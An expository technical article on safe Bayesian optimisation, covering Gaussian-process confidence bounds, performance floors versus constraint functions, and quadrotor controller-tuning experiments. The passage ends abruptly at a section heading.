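# Safe Bayesian optimisation: performance floors, constraint functions and probabilistic guarantees

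## The problem and the tools it needs

Safe Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for tuning an unknown system by trial while avoiding trials that would do harm. The system may be a robot, a chemical process or a medical device. Its operator can adjust a few parameters but has no formula that links them to the result, and so must run the system to learn how well a setting works. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation fits a probability model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next run, which keeps the number of runs small. The safe version also requires that, with high probability, no run in the entire search falls below a stated level of performance or breaks a stated constraint.

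The field dates from two 2015 papers. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm on which most later methods build. Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, sought a model rather than an optimum. They wanted to learn how machines such as combustion engines and gas turbines behave while keeping measurements out of critical regions, and they proved an upper bound on the probability of failure.

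### Two gains on a quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) tuned the position controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor aircraft. Many times a second, the controller computes a desired pitch angle u = a₁(p − r) + a₂v, where p is the drone's position, r its target position and v its velocity. The numbers a₁ and a₂, called gains, together form one *setting*, written x = (a₁, a₂).

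A *trial* is one flight. The drone receives a command to move one metre, cameras record the next five seconds, and a formula turns the recording into a score, which is higher when errors are small and control effort is modest. Two flights with the same gains get different scores, mostly because the drone never starts from exactly the same place. So the score of trial t is y_t = f(x_t) + ε_t, where f is the objective, an unknown function of the setting x_t, and ε_t is noise.

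The search covered 10,000 pairs of gains, with each gain between −0.6 and 0.1. The engineers knew one pair that worked, (−0.4, −0.4), with which the drone stayed in the air but flew badly. Gains much lower than −0.4 make the drone unstable, and positive gains certainly crash it. The engineers could not calculate f, because the drone also runs a proprietary on-board controller whose dynamics they did not know.

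A safety requirement for such a search can be a *performance floor* h, meaning that every setting x tried must satisfy f(x) ≥ h. It can also use separate *constraint functions* g_i, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during the flight. A setting is *safe* when g_i(x) ≥ 0 for every i, and the floor is the special case g = f − h.

### Gaussian processes and kernels

The methods need a model that predicts results at untried settings and gives a margin of error for each prediction. Nearly all the methods use a *Gaussian process* (GP), a probability model over functions in which the values at any finite list of settings follow a joint normal distribution. A mean function, usually zero, and a *kernel* k(x, x′) specify the GP completely. The kernel is the covariance between the values at x and x′. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues,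 2025) informally describes it as a measure of how similar two inputs are.

Two kernels recur throughout the literature. With r for the distance between x and x′, and a *lengthscale* ℓ that fixes what counts as near, they are:

- squared exponential: k(x, x′) = exp(−r²/2ℓ²)
- Matérn with smoothness 3/2: k(x, x′) = (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ)

Both kernels equal 1 when the settings coincide and fall towards 0 as they move apart. At a distance of one lengthscale, the squared exponential kernel is 0.61 and the Matérn kernel is 0.48. Random functions from a squared exponential GP have derivatives of every order, while those from a Matérn GP are less smooth. For the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues used the Matérn kernel multiplied by a prior variance, with a lengthscale of 0.05 for each gain.

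After t trials, conditioning the GP on the results gives a new GP, the posterior, whose mean and variance at any setting x have closed formulas:

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x)

Here the vector y_t holds the t scores observed so far. K_t is the t × t matrix of kernel values k(x_i, x_j) between tried settings, k_t(x) is the column of kernel values between each tried setting and x, λ is the noise variance that the model assumes, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of past scores, with weights that depend on how x relates to the tried settings. The variance starts at its prior level k(x, x), and the trials reduce it. The variance formula does not include the scores, so with a fixed kernel, an alarmingly low score lowers the mean nearby but does not widen the margin of error.

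As an example, suppose k(x, x) = 1, λ = 0.01, and the only setting tried, x₁, returned a score of 1. At x₁ the posterior mean is 1/1.01 = 0.99 and the standard deviation is √(1 − 1/1.01) = 0.10. At a setting whose kernel value with x₁ is 0.5, the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Far from x₁, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the same as before the trial.

### Why the standard rule tries unsafe settings

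The usual way to choose the next trial is GP-UCB, short for Gaussian process upper confidence bound, which Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed. It selects the setting with the highest optimistic estimate:

x_t = the x that maximises μ_{t−1}(x) + β_t σ_{t−1}(x)

The *scaling factor* β_t is the number of posterior standard deviations in the bound. (Srinivas and colleagues write √β_t for this factor.) A setting's bound can be high because its predicted value is high or because little is known about it, so the rule sometimes refines good settings and sometimes tries unfamiliar ones. This works well when a bad trial wastes only time. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the average shortfall from the best possible score goes to zero as trials accumulate.

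The same optimism is a problem when bad trials do damage. In the one-trial example, with β = 2 and a floor of h = 0, the upper bound peaks at 2.23, at settings whose kernel value with x₁ is about 0.45. For a squared exponential kernel, these settings are about 1.3 lengthscales from x₁. GP-UCB would try one of them next, even though the lower bound there is −1.35, so the model allows values far below the floor. The lower bound stays above the floor only within about 0.46 lengthscales of x₁.

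According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, a normal Bayesian optimisation algorithm would start on the quadrotor with the gains (0.1, 0.1), where the uncertainty is largest. That is the corner of the grid farthest from the known pair, and the controller there is unstable.

Sui and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they ran GP-UCB on problems with a floor. In one test the settings were films, the scores were a user's recorded ratings, and the floor was the mean rating in the data. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, the fourth film GP-UCB recommended scored below the floor. GP-UCB also violated the floor rather quickly in a test on recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries, where poor electrode configurations are often painful. The algorithm was working as designed in both cases, because its rule places no restriction on which settings it may try.

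### Safe optimisation and constrained optimisation

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *safe* Bayesian optimisation, in which every trial must satisfy the constraints, from *constrained* Bayesian optimisation, in which only the final answer must satisfy them and the search may break them on the way. Earlier reviews often treated the two as one problem.

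A controller tuned to use as little energy as possible needs a constraint. Without a limit on tracking error, the best answer would be to set all gains to zero and let the machine do nothing. A constrained method can learn where the limit lies by crossing it. The algorithm for unknown constraints that Gelbart and colleagues published in 2014 works this way, and *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) distinguishes its own approach from theirs for that reason. In a simulator, the constrained formulation is probably the better choice, since a violation is informative and uses only computing time. A safe method gives up that information and has to infer where the limit lies from trials that stay within it.

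Some problems fall in between. Stenger and colleagues describe methods with a failure budget, which allow a limited number of violations over the whole search, and methods for crash constraints, where a failed trial returns no score, only the fact that it failed. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) argues that when a crash only wastes a run, tolerating a few crashes permits bolder exploration and can lead to a better final result. Strictly safe methods are for cases where one violation may destroy the robot or hurt the patient.

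### What has to be known in advance

Sui and colleagues call the safe problem "hopeless" without assumptions, for two reasons. One is that the first trial has to be chosen without data, when any setting might be below the floor. The methods therefore require a *seed set* S₀ of settings already known to be safe. Engineers can often get one from simulation or experience, and its settings need not perform well.

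The other obstacle is that data about tried settings imply nothing about untried ones unless f is regular in some way. After good flights with fifty pairs of gains, a fifty-first pair could still cause a crash, however close it is to the others. Some limit on how f varies must therefore come from outside the data.

The simplest limit is a *Lipschitz constant* L, the largest change in the function's value per unit of distance between settings:

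|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

where d is the distance. If f(x′) lies 0.5 above the floor and L = 10, every setting within 0.05 of x′ is safe too, and nobody needs to fly there to find out. If the only seed sits exactly on the floor, that radius shrinks to zero and the search cannot leave its starting point. This is why Berkenkamp and colleagues warn against setting the floor equal to the performance of the initial controller.

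A Lipschitz constant would be enough if trials returned exact values. They return noisy ones, so the methods also need a margin of error for f itself, and the usual proofs obtain it from a second measure of regularity, the norm of f in a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS). The construction starts from the kernel. Fix one argument of k at a setting x_i, and k(·, x_i) is a bump centred there. Add up n such bumps with weights α_i, positive or negative:

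f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + α_n k(x, x_n)

The squared *RKHS norm* of this function is

‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j) = αᵀKα

where α is the column of weights and K the matrix of kernel values between the centres. The RKHS of the kernel contains all such sums together with the limits of sequences of them that converge in this norm. A single bump of height 2, with k(x, x) = 1, has ‖f‖² = 2 · 1 · 2 = 4 and so a norm of 2.

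With two bumps, the norm depends on roughness as well as height. Suppose the centres are close enough that the kernel value between them is 0.9. Weights of 0.526 on both give a function equal to 1 at both centres, with a norm of 1.03. To make the function equal 1 at one centre and −1 at the other, the weights must be 10 and −10, and the norm rises to √20, about 4.5. The norm is larger because the function must change from 1 to −1 over a short distance, even though its values at the centres are the same size as before.

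Two inequalities make the norm useful for safety. Kanagawa and colleagues derive the bound |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ √k(x, x), so a function of norm 2 never exceeds 2 in size when k(x, x) = 1. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, note a similar limit on differences, which for k(x, x) = 1 becomes

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(2 − 2k(x, x′))

The function that swings from 1 to −1 meets this limit exactly, since √20 · √0.2 = 2. For the squared exponential kernel, the square root is at most r/ℓ. If we assume a *norm bound* B, so that ‖f‖ ≤ B, then f therefore has a Lipschitz constant of B/ℓ.

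The converse fails because a function with a sharp kink can have a small Lipschitz constant but lie outside the squared exponential RKHS, where every function is infinitely differentiable. A norm bound is therefore a stronger assumption than a Lipschitz constant, and it is harder to relate to anything an engineer can measure.

The noise needs a limit too. Some proofs assume *bounded noise*, |ε_t| ≤ R with mean zero given the past. Others ask only for *R-sub-Gaussian* noise, which Chowdhury and Gopalan define by the condition that, for every real number s and given everything that happened before the noise of trial t,

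E[exp(s ε_t)] ≤ exp(s²R²/2)

Under this condition, the probability of an error above c in size is at most 2 exp(−c²/2R²), a standard Gaussian tail bound. Normal noise with standard deviation R satisfies the condition, and so does zero-mean noise between −R and R. The noise must also average zero, so a sensor that always reads slightly high violates the condition. A sensor that occasionally returns a wildly wrong number may violate it too.

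### Two meanings of "with high probability"

Every guarantee in this field allows a small *failure probability* δ. This probability can be of two different kinds, and the GP formulas look the same for both.

A *Bayesian* guarantee treats the function f as random. The proof assumes that f is drawn from the GP that the algorithm uses, and the probability is taken over both the draw and the noise. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm may fail in up to 5 per cent of runs, averaged over all the functions that the GP could have produced. The guarantee would therefore still hold if the algorithm failed in every run on one function in twenty and never on the others, and the owner of a particular drone cannot tell which kind of function it has.

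In a *frequentist* guarantee, the function is fixed but unknown, and only the noise is random. The guarantee holds separately for each function with ‖f‖ ≤ B. If the engineer could repeat the whole search on the same drone many times, at most 5 per cent of the searches would go wrong. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that an adversary could pick the function, as long as its norm is within the bound. The GP is used only to calculate a mean and a width. Chowdhury and Gopalan describe it as "only an aid to algorithm design", unconnected to how the rewards arise.

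SafeOpt's guarantee is frequentist. As Fiedler and colleagues explain, the probability concerns the process that generates the data, not f. This is more relevant than a Bayesian guarantee for a machine that must not break, but it requires somebody to supply a value for B.

Assuming that a function resembles a typical GP draw does not imply that it has a modest norm. If the kernel matrix K at n settings is invertible and the vector of values v at those settings is drawn from the GP, the smallest squared norm of any function passing through those values is vᵀK⁻¹v, which averages exactly n over draws. A draw on a grid of 100 settings therefore needs a norm of about 10, and one on a grid of 10,000 settings, the size of the quadrotor's, needs about 100. As the grid becomes finer, the norm grows without limit. On a continuous domain, with a kernel such as the squared exponential, a GP draw has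 infinite norm with probability one.

Srinivas and colleagues proved results for GP-UCB in both settings and observe that neither setting covers the other. The gap is narrower than an infinite norm suggests, since Kanagawa and colleagues review conditions under which the draws belong to a slightly larger RKHS of slightly rougher functions. But the norm bound in the safety proofs refers to the kernel that the algorithm uses, so an engineer who regards the score function as a typical draw from the GP with that kernel cannot give a finite B for a continuous range of gains.

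## Stating safety as a performance floor or as separate constraints

Anyone setting up a safe search has to decide which quantity the safety limit applies to. Sui and colleagues applied it to the score that the search maximises, which gives the performance floor:

f(x_t) ≥ h

Berkenkamp and colleagues generalised this in 2016 to q constraint functions that are separate from the score:

maximise f(x) subject to g_i(x) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, q

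SafeOpt-MC is a version of the SafeOpt algorithm for multiple constraints (MC). A performance floor h on the objective f is the case with a single constraint, q = 1 and g₁ = f − h.

The constraint can always be written with zero on the right-hand side, because a constant can shift any limit. If a robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from an obstacle, g(x) is the smallest distance during the trial minus 0.3. A motor current that must stay between two values needs two constraint functions, one for each limit. If the engineer can already express a limit in terms of the settings, it needs no constraint function, because the search can leave out the forbidden settings.

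Performance and safety are separated because they often conflict. Berkenkamp and colleagues note, for example, that a robot's shortest path may pass close to an obstacle, and that a high-gain controller may have a low average tracking error but overshoot its target and demand more than the actuators allow.

Both formulations restrict the noise-free values f(x) and g_i(x), not the noisy measurements. If f(x) is 0.1 above the floor and the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1, x counts as safe, but about 16 per cent of trials with x score below the floor. This is harmless if the noise comes from the sensor. If it comes from real variation between trials, such as a patient feeling more pain on some days than others, the floor should be higher to allow for it. With the floor set 0.2 above the level that does harm, at most about 2 per cent of trials at any safe setting would fall below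 that level.

### One model for the objective and the constraints

The proofs for SafeOpt deal with a single unknown function. To reuse them, Berkenkamp and colleagues combined the objective and the constraints into one *surrogate function* with an extra index:

s(x, 0) = f(x), and s(x, i) = g_i(x) for i = 1, …, q

(They write h for this function, the letter that Sui and colleagues use for the floor.) The inputs are now pairs (x, i), so the GP needs only a kernel that compares these pairs, and the formulas for the posterior mean and variance stay the same. Each trial adds q + 1 readings to the data instead of one. A single failure probability δ covers the bounds on all the functions together, whereas separate models would have to split δ between them, for instance by allowing each function δ/(q + 1).

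For an objective and one constraint, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest a kernel of this form:

- between two values of f: k_f(x, x′) + k_fg(x, x′)
- between two values of g: k_g(x, x′) + k_fg(x, x′)
- between a value of f and a value of g: k_fg(x, x′)

It amounts to assuming that f and g are each the sum of a part they share and a part of their own. If k_fg is zero, readings of f carry no information about g.

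How much a shared component helps depends on the noise. Suppose that f and g each have prior variance 1, of which 0.8 is shared, and that one trial measures both at x. If both readings have noise variance 0.01, the reading of f reduces the posterior standard deviation of g(x) only from 0.100 to 0.099, because the reading of g is already precise. If only the reading of g is noisier, with variance 1, the reading of f reduces the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.52. SafeOpt-MC measures every function in every trial, so correlation probably matters most when a safety sensor is noisy and the score is precise. Berkenkamp and colleagues did not compare correlated and independent kernels in their experiments.

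The kernel above can only express agreement between f and g at the same setting, but performance and safety often disagree. With the same numbers, a surrogate function that has f = 1 and g = −1 at some setting needs an RKHS norm of at least 3.2, compared with 1.4 under independent kernels. An engineer who assumes agreement and picks a norm bound of 2 therefore rules out this case, in which a setting performs well but is unsafe. Reversing the sign of the cross term would express a trade-off instead. If nobody knows the sign, independent kernels seem the more cautious choice.

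The proofs also assume that noise is independent across the different readings. This is doubtful on a drone, because a bad starting position can affect both the score and the constraint reading of the same flight. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the kernel could include such correlated noise, but they leave it out of their analysis.

The constraints could be merged into one function, g(x) = min_i g_i(x), which is non-negative exactly when all of them are. This would be simpler than keeping them separate, but the minimum of two smooth functions usually has a kink where they cross, and functions in the squared exponential RKHS cannot have kinks. Merging also loses the information about which constraint is close to being violated.

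### The linear controller and its floor

The quadrotor search with two gains, a₁ and a₂, used a performance floor and no separate constraint. Berkenkamp and colleagues calculated a raw score c(x) for each flight by squaring the position error, velocity, pitch angle, angular velocity and control input at each of 350 time steps, then taking the negative of the weighted sum of these squares. The highest possible score is zero, for a perfect flight, so every real flight has a negative score.

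They wanted a floor relative to the starting controller x₀. The formula that they print is

f(x) = c(x) − 0.95 c(x₀), with f(x) ≥ 0 required

This cannot be what they meant, because the starting controller would violate its own performance floor. If c(x₀) = −100, then f(x₀) = −100 + 95 = −5. Only controllers at least 5 per cent better than the starting one would count as safe.

The formula is the same in the 2015 preprint by Berkenkamp and colleagues, the longer 2016 paper and their 2021 journal version, but the surrounding text contradicts it. In the 2016 paper, the stated purpose is to avoid controllers that perform significantly worse than the initial one. In a two-page 2015 workshop paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest a threshold at 95 per cent of the initial controller's performance, which is below the initial performance when scores are positive. The error probably came from applying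 that percentage to a negative score.

The reported search also fits a lower floor. Under the printed formula, repeated flights with the starting gains would average below the floor. A zero-mean GP fitted to them would predict a value of zero or less for every other pair of gains, so no lower bound could reach the floor and the search would never leave its starting point. The floor should therefore lie slightly below the starting score:

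c(x) ≥ c(x₀) − 0.05 |c(x₀)|

With c(x₀) = −100, this permits scores down to −105. Because of the absolute value, the rule works for positive and negative scores alike.

None of the search's 30 flights scored below the floor. The first three used gains very close to the starting pair, which established a small region of safe settings. The next flights used more widely spread gains and enlarged that region, and later ones clustered around the best gains. The drone made the one-metre move quickly and smoothly with those gains. A laptop chose each new pair in well under a second, and nobody had to intervene between flights.

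This single search shows that the method can work on real hardware but gives little evidence of how often it fails. A method that fell below the performance floor in half of all searches would still have a 50% chance of completing any one search without doing so.

### A crash that the tracking error gave no warning of

Berkenkamp and colleagues then tuned a more sophisticated controller on the same one-metre move. It computes a commanded acceleration from the errors in position and velocity:

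acceleration = (1/τ²) × position error + (2ζ/τ) × velocity error

The two adjustable parameters are the time constant τ, which sets how quickly the drone should respond, and the damping ratio ζ, which restrains oscillation. The search started from τ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.8. A smaller τ makes the drone respond more aggressively. For one metre of position error, the controller commands an acceleration of about 1.2 m/s² at τ = 0.9 and about 11 m/s² at τ = 0.3, which is more than the acceleration of gravity.

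The score now depended only on tracking error, the root-mean-square distance between the drone and its target over five seconds. The printed formula has another sign error and gives larger tracking errors a higher score, although the stated goal was to minimise them. The floor was again set relative to the starting controller, at 75 per cent instead of 95.

With this floor as the only safety requirement, the region that the algorithm classified as safe grew to include time constants as low as 0.3. Then the drone had a serious crash, and the team stopped the experiment. High gains amplify measurement noise, and the drone can respond to that noise so strongly that it loses control.

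The team repeated the search with a second requirement. A quadrotor that is close to losing control oscillates around its target, so its angular velocity is high. They therefore limited the largest angular velocity during the flight to 0.5 radians per second:

g₂(x) = 0.5 − max_k |ω_k|

where ω_k is the angular velocity at time step k. With this constraint, the search stopped expanding before it reached the dangerous time constants. It moved towards higher damping ratios instead, which allowed slightly smaller values of τ without violating the limit. The best controller found combined a small time constant with strong damping.

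Berkenkamp and colleagues report that the one-metre move is difficult to perform with an angular velocity below 0.4, which left a narrow margin, with g₂ typically less than 0.1. Their model gave g₂ a prior standard deviation of 0.25 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, as large as the margin itself. If a setting has g₂ = 0.1 and its readings average to the true value, and the bounds are two standard deviations wide on each side, it takes five flights at that setting before the lower bound rises above zero. Flights at neighbouring settings also help, so the real search may not have needed five flights at each one, but a tight limit and noisy readings together still increase the number of flights needed.

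In a third task the drone followed a circle of radius one metre at one metre per second. The performance floor was a fixed maximum tracking error of 0.2 metres, and the 0.5 limit now applied to angular velocity around both of the drone's horizontal axes. The starting controller responded so slowly that the drone lagged behind its target and flew a smaller circle. The search found a smaller time constant that made the drone follow the circle closely, and every flight stayed within both limits. Aggressive settings were safe in this task because the target moved steadily instead of jumping by a metre.

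### When a score can stand in for safety

A floor on the score protects the system only if harmful settings score below it and the score falls gradually as settings approach them. Tracking error fails the second condition. A crashed drone is far from its target, so it would score below the floor, but only after the crash. Among settings that don't cause a crash, a more aggressive controller reaches the target sooner and would not be expected to score worse.

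According to the journal version by Berkenkamp and colleagues, the linear controller's score behaved better because it included the control input. High gains lower that score even when the flight stays under control, so it declines before the drone becomes unstable. The score based on tracking error had no such term, and its sudden drop at the crash also violated the assumptions that justify using a GP. If a score falls by 1 between two settings 0.01 apart, its Lipschitz constant is at least 100. An engineer who had seen only the smooth side of the drop might have estimated 2, and would then certify settings up to fifty times too far away.

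*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019) distinguishes unsafe behaviour caused by a learning system's ignorance of its environment from unsafe behaviour caused by an objective that fails to express what people want. The second kind would occur even with a perfect model, and the thesis addresses only the first. The crash is also of the first kind, since anyone who knew the tracking error at every setting could have used the floor to exclude it. A controller that follows its target accurately while overheating the motors is of the second kind. It would pass a floor on tracking error however accurate the model of f was, and only a different score or a separate constraint on temperature could exclude it.

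A separate constraint is also a proxy for what people care about. Rotating at 0.5 radians per second does not damage a drone. The limit worked because angular velocity rises before the drone loses control, so safe flights provide evidence of how close it is to doing so. An engineer choosing between a floor and a constraint can check whether each quantity would get worse during flights that are still safe.

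### Absolute and relative floors

An absolute floor suits a score with a physical meaning, where the floor can be a limit such as 0.2 metres on the circle or a level of pain that a patient should not have to bear. The floor does not depend on the setting from which the search starts.

A relative floor is easier to set than an absolute one when the score is an arbitrary mixture. The linear controller's score depends on the weights given to position, speed and control effort, so nobody could say in advance whether a score of −80 was dangerous. It is still meaningful to require that new settings perform not much worse than the existing controller. This requirement relies on the starting controller being comfortably safe, because the floor permits somewhat worse settings.

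A larger permitted drop in performance lets the search expand faster at the start, because the radius that a Lipschitz constant certifies as safe around the starting setting is proportional to that setting's margin above the floor. Permitting a drop of 25 per cent instead of 5 per cent makes the initial radius five times as large, but it also allows worse trials.

Noise makes a relative floor harder to set, because the true starting score is unknown. In the preprint, Berkenkamp and colleagues set the noise standard deviation for the linear controller at 10 per cent of the starting controller's performance. Suppose the true starting score is −100, the noise is normal with standard deviation 10, and the engineer places the floor 5 per cent below the score of a single flight. If that flight scores −90, the floor is −94.5, and the starting controller counts as unsafe because its true score is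 below the floor. The floor ends up above the true starting score in about 32 per cent of cases. Averaging 16 flights before setting the floor reduces this to about 3 per cent.

### Every trial or the running total

Some problems need a floor only on accumulated performance. *Conservative bandits* are methods for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards while never falling far behind a known baseline option. If the baseline x₀ has a positive average reward f(x₀), the requirement after every trial t is

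f(x₁) + … + f(x_t) ≥ (1 − α) t f(x₀)

where α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the operator is willing to give up. This suits a company that tests new web page designs and wants its total revenue to stay close to what the old design would have earned. A poor day is acceptable if earlier days have paid for it.

The requirement on the running total is much weaker than a floor on each trial. Suppose the baseline scores 10 and α = 0.1, so the total after t trials must be at least 9t. After 20 baseline trials the total is 200, and after the next trial it must be at least 189, so the 21st trial may score as low as −11. After 100 baseline trials, the next may score as low as −91. A floor of 9 on every trial would forbid both scores and would also guarantee the required total.

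A requirement on the running total is wrong for a drone or a patient, because good trials do not undo a crash or an injury. It also becomes more permissive as the search goes on, because each cautious trial increases the loss that a later trial is allowed to cause.

### Constraints that return only pass or fail

The formulation g_i(x) ≥ 0 assumes that each trial returns a number showing how far the system was from its limit. But some tests show only whether the system passed, such as whether a part held or a robot stayed upright.

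Pass/fail results give a safe search very little information, because every trial passes as long as the search succeeds. If g is a draw from a GP with mean 0, variance 1 and a squared exponential kernel k, and a trial at x shows only that g(x) ≥ 0, the chance that a neighbour x′ is unsafe is arccos(k(x, x′))/π. To keep this chance below 1 per cent, the next setting must lie within 0.03 lengthscales of x. If the trial had returned the exact value g(x) = 1, the same risk would allow a step of 0.41 lengthscales, about thirteen times as far. Repeating the pass/fail test at x would not help, since the answer is already known.

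With the *crash constraints* that Stenger and colleagues distinguish from safe optimisation, a failed trial also produces no score. For example, if a robot falls after one second, its average walking speed over ten seconds can't be measured. The search can continue if failed trials are given a very low artificial score, but this creates a sudden drop like the one in the tracking-error experiment, which a GP with a smooth kernel fits badly. Another option is to model the probability of failure separately from the score. Fitting that model requires failed trials as well as successful ones, so it is suitable when a crash only wastes time.

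If failures are unacceptable, the engineer has to find a measurement that changes before a failure occurs. For the quadrotor, the angular velocity constraint replaced a pass-or-fail crash result with a number that could be measured on every safe flight. The force on a robot's bumper is also a number, but it is no more useful than pass or fail because it stays at zero until the collision. The distance to the obstacle would be better because it shrinks as the robot approaches.

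## Computing confidence bounds that hold at every setting and every trial

Floors and constraint functions both restrict noise-free values that nobody can observe. A safe search therefore has to work with a lower and an upper confidence bound:

l_t(x) = μ_{t−1}(x) − β_t σ_{t−1}(x)

u_t(x) = μ_{t−1}(x) + β_t σ_{t−1}(x)

The GP formulas supply the mean and standard deviation from the t − 1 trials before trial t, so only the scaling factor β_t is missing. As Fiedler and colleagues formulate the requirement, the following must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

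l_t(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ u_t(x) for all settings x and all trials t ≥ 1

A constraint function g_i needs bounds of the same kind.

### Why an ordinary 95 per cent interval is not enough

The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of an estimate. Its 95 per cent coverage applies to a single quantity chosen before the data were seen, but a safe search checks thousands of settings. Suppose that 1,000 settings are all slightly unsafe and that the errors in their estimates are independent. Each interval has a 2.5 per cent chance of lying entirely above the true value, so about 25 of these settings could appear safe, and a search that looks for high lower bounds will find them. In practice, errors at neighbouring settings are correlated, which reduces the number of separate chances to go wrong, but many remain.

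The search also recalculates its intervals after every trial, and one wrong interval can be enough to cause an unsafe trial. If an engineer measures one setting repeatedly, with normally distributed noise, and computes a new 95 per cent interval after each reading, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19 per cent after 10 readings and 37 per cent after 100. It approaches 100 per cent as the number of readings grows.

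Finally, the algorithm chooses its own data, which can bias its estimates. Suppose the true value at a setting is 0 and the noise is normal with standard deviation 1. The algorithm takes one reading and uses it as the estimate if it is positive. If it is negative, the algorithm takes a second reading and averages the two. Each reading is unbiased, but the final estimate is on average 0.2 too high, because averaging shrinks the negative errors while the positive ones stay at full size.

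All of this is easy to handle if f is a random draw from the GP. For a finite set of |D| settings, Srinivas and colleagues prove that a suitable factor is

β_t = √(2 ln(|D| π² t² / 6δ))

Given the results so far, f(x) is then normal with the posterior mean and standard deviation, whatever rule picked the earlier settings. The chance that f(x) falls outside its bounds at one setting and one trial is at most exp(−β_t²/2), and these chances sum to at most δ over all settings and trials. For the quadrotor's 10,000 pairs of gains and δ = 0.05, the factor β_t is 5.0 at the first trial and 6.2 at the thirtieth. This guarantee is Bayesian, but SafeOpt's is frequentist and so needs a different proof.

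### Separating bias from noise

In the derivation that follows, μ, σ, K and k(x) refer to the data available before trial t. The posterior mean gives the past scores the weights w = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x). Each score is a true value plus noise, so the error of the mean has two parts:

f(x) − μ(x) = [f(x) − Σ_i w_i f(x_i)] − Σ_i w_i ε_i

The term in brackets is the *bias*, the error that would remain if every reading were exact. The norm bound B limits it. The inequality that limits the difference between f at two settings extends to weighted sums:

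|f(x) − Σ_i w_i f(x_i)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖k(·, x) − Σ_i w_i k(·, x_i)‖

The function on the right is a sum of bumps, so the formula αᵀKα gives its squared norm as σ²(x) − λ Σ_i w_i², which is at most σ²(x). The bias is therefore at most Bσ(x). This step involves no probability. The standard deviation of a probability model appears in a guarantee about a fixed function because σ(x) limits the bias for every function of norm 1.

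For the noise part, Chowdhury and Gopalan use a similar inequality:

|Σ_i w_i ε_i| ≤ (σ(x)/√λ) · N, where N² = εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε

Here ε is the vector of past noise values. The setting x affects only σ(x), while N is a single random number. A bound on N therefore covers every setting at once, even on a continuous range, and the proof doesn't depend on the number of settings.

A martingale argument then limits N at every trial. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on the noise. The gambler fixes a function g in advance, and trial s multiplies the gambler's wealth by

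exp(g(x_s) ε_s − R² g(x_s)²/2)

If the noise is R-sub-Gaussian, this factor averages at most 1 given everything that happened before the noise of trial s. This holds even when the algorithm uses earlier results to choose x_s, because it chooses before the new noise arises. The gambler's wealth is therefore a *supermartingale*, a process that cannot grow on average. Since the wealth is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, which makes the bound valid at all trials simultaneously.

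A single function g would control only one weighted sum of the noise. The proof therefore averages the gambler's wealth over random functions g drawn from a GP. For a suitably scaled GP, the average has a closed form:

exp(N²/2R²) / √det(I + K/λ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, this quantity stays below 1/δ at all trials. Solving for N gives

N ≤ R √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Dividing this limit by √λ and adding B gives a valid scaling factor.

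### From 700 standard deviations to about six

The first SafeOpt paper did not use this formula. Sui and colleagues took an older factor from Srinivas and colleagues. With B as a limit on the norm itself, it is

β_t = √(2B² + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ))

It applies to noise that never exceeds a known limit R in size, with the nominal variance λ set to R². The symbol γ_t stands for the *maximum information gain*, the most that t noisy observations can reveal about the function under the GP model:

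γ_t = the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/λ) over all choices of t settings

With t = 10, γ_t = 5 and δ = 0.01, the factor is about 700 for any moderate B. Suppose the posterior mean at some setting is 1 above the floor and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The setting can be certified only once its posterior standard deviation falls below 1/700, which would take nearly 5,000 trials at that setting even if β_t stopped growing. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) calls the bound "quite loose". The bound is loose because its proof controls the error trial by trial with a general tail inequality for martingales, which introduces large constants and logarithms.

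Chowdhury and Gopalan replaced it in 2017 with

β_t = B + R √(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

With the same γ and δ, and with B = 2 and R = 1, β_t is 6.6. The noise only has to be R-sub-Gaussian, but the theorem requires k(x, x) ≤ 1 and sets λ, the nominal noise variance, to 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of trials. λ is therefore always above 1. Using a smaller λ requires replacing R with R/√λ, which makes β_t larger.

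The factor from the derivation above needs no γ:

β_t = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K_{t−1}/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Fiedler and colleagues obtain this bound by combining results from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis, and note that machine learning researchers have seldom used it. The bound holds for R-sub-Gaussian noise and any positive λ fixed in advance. The nominal variance need not match the real noise, but R must be large enough.

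### What the information gain costs

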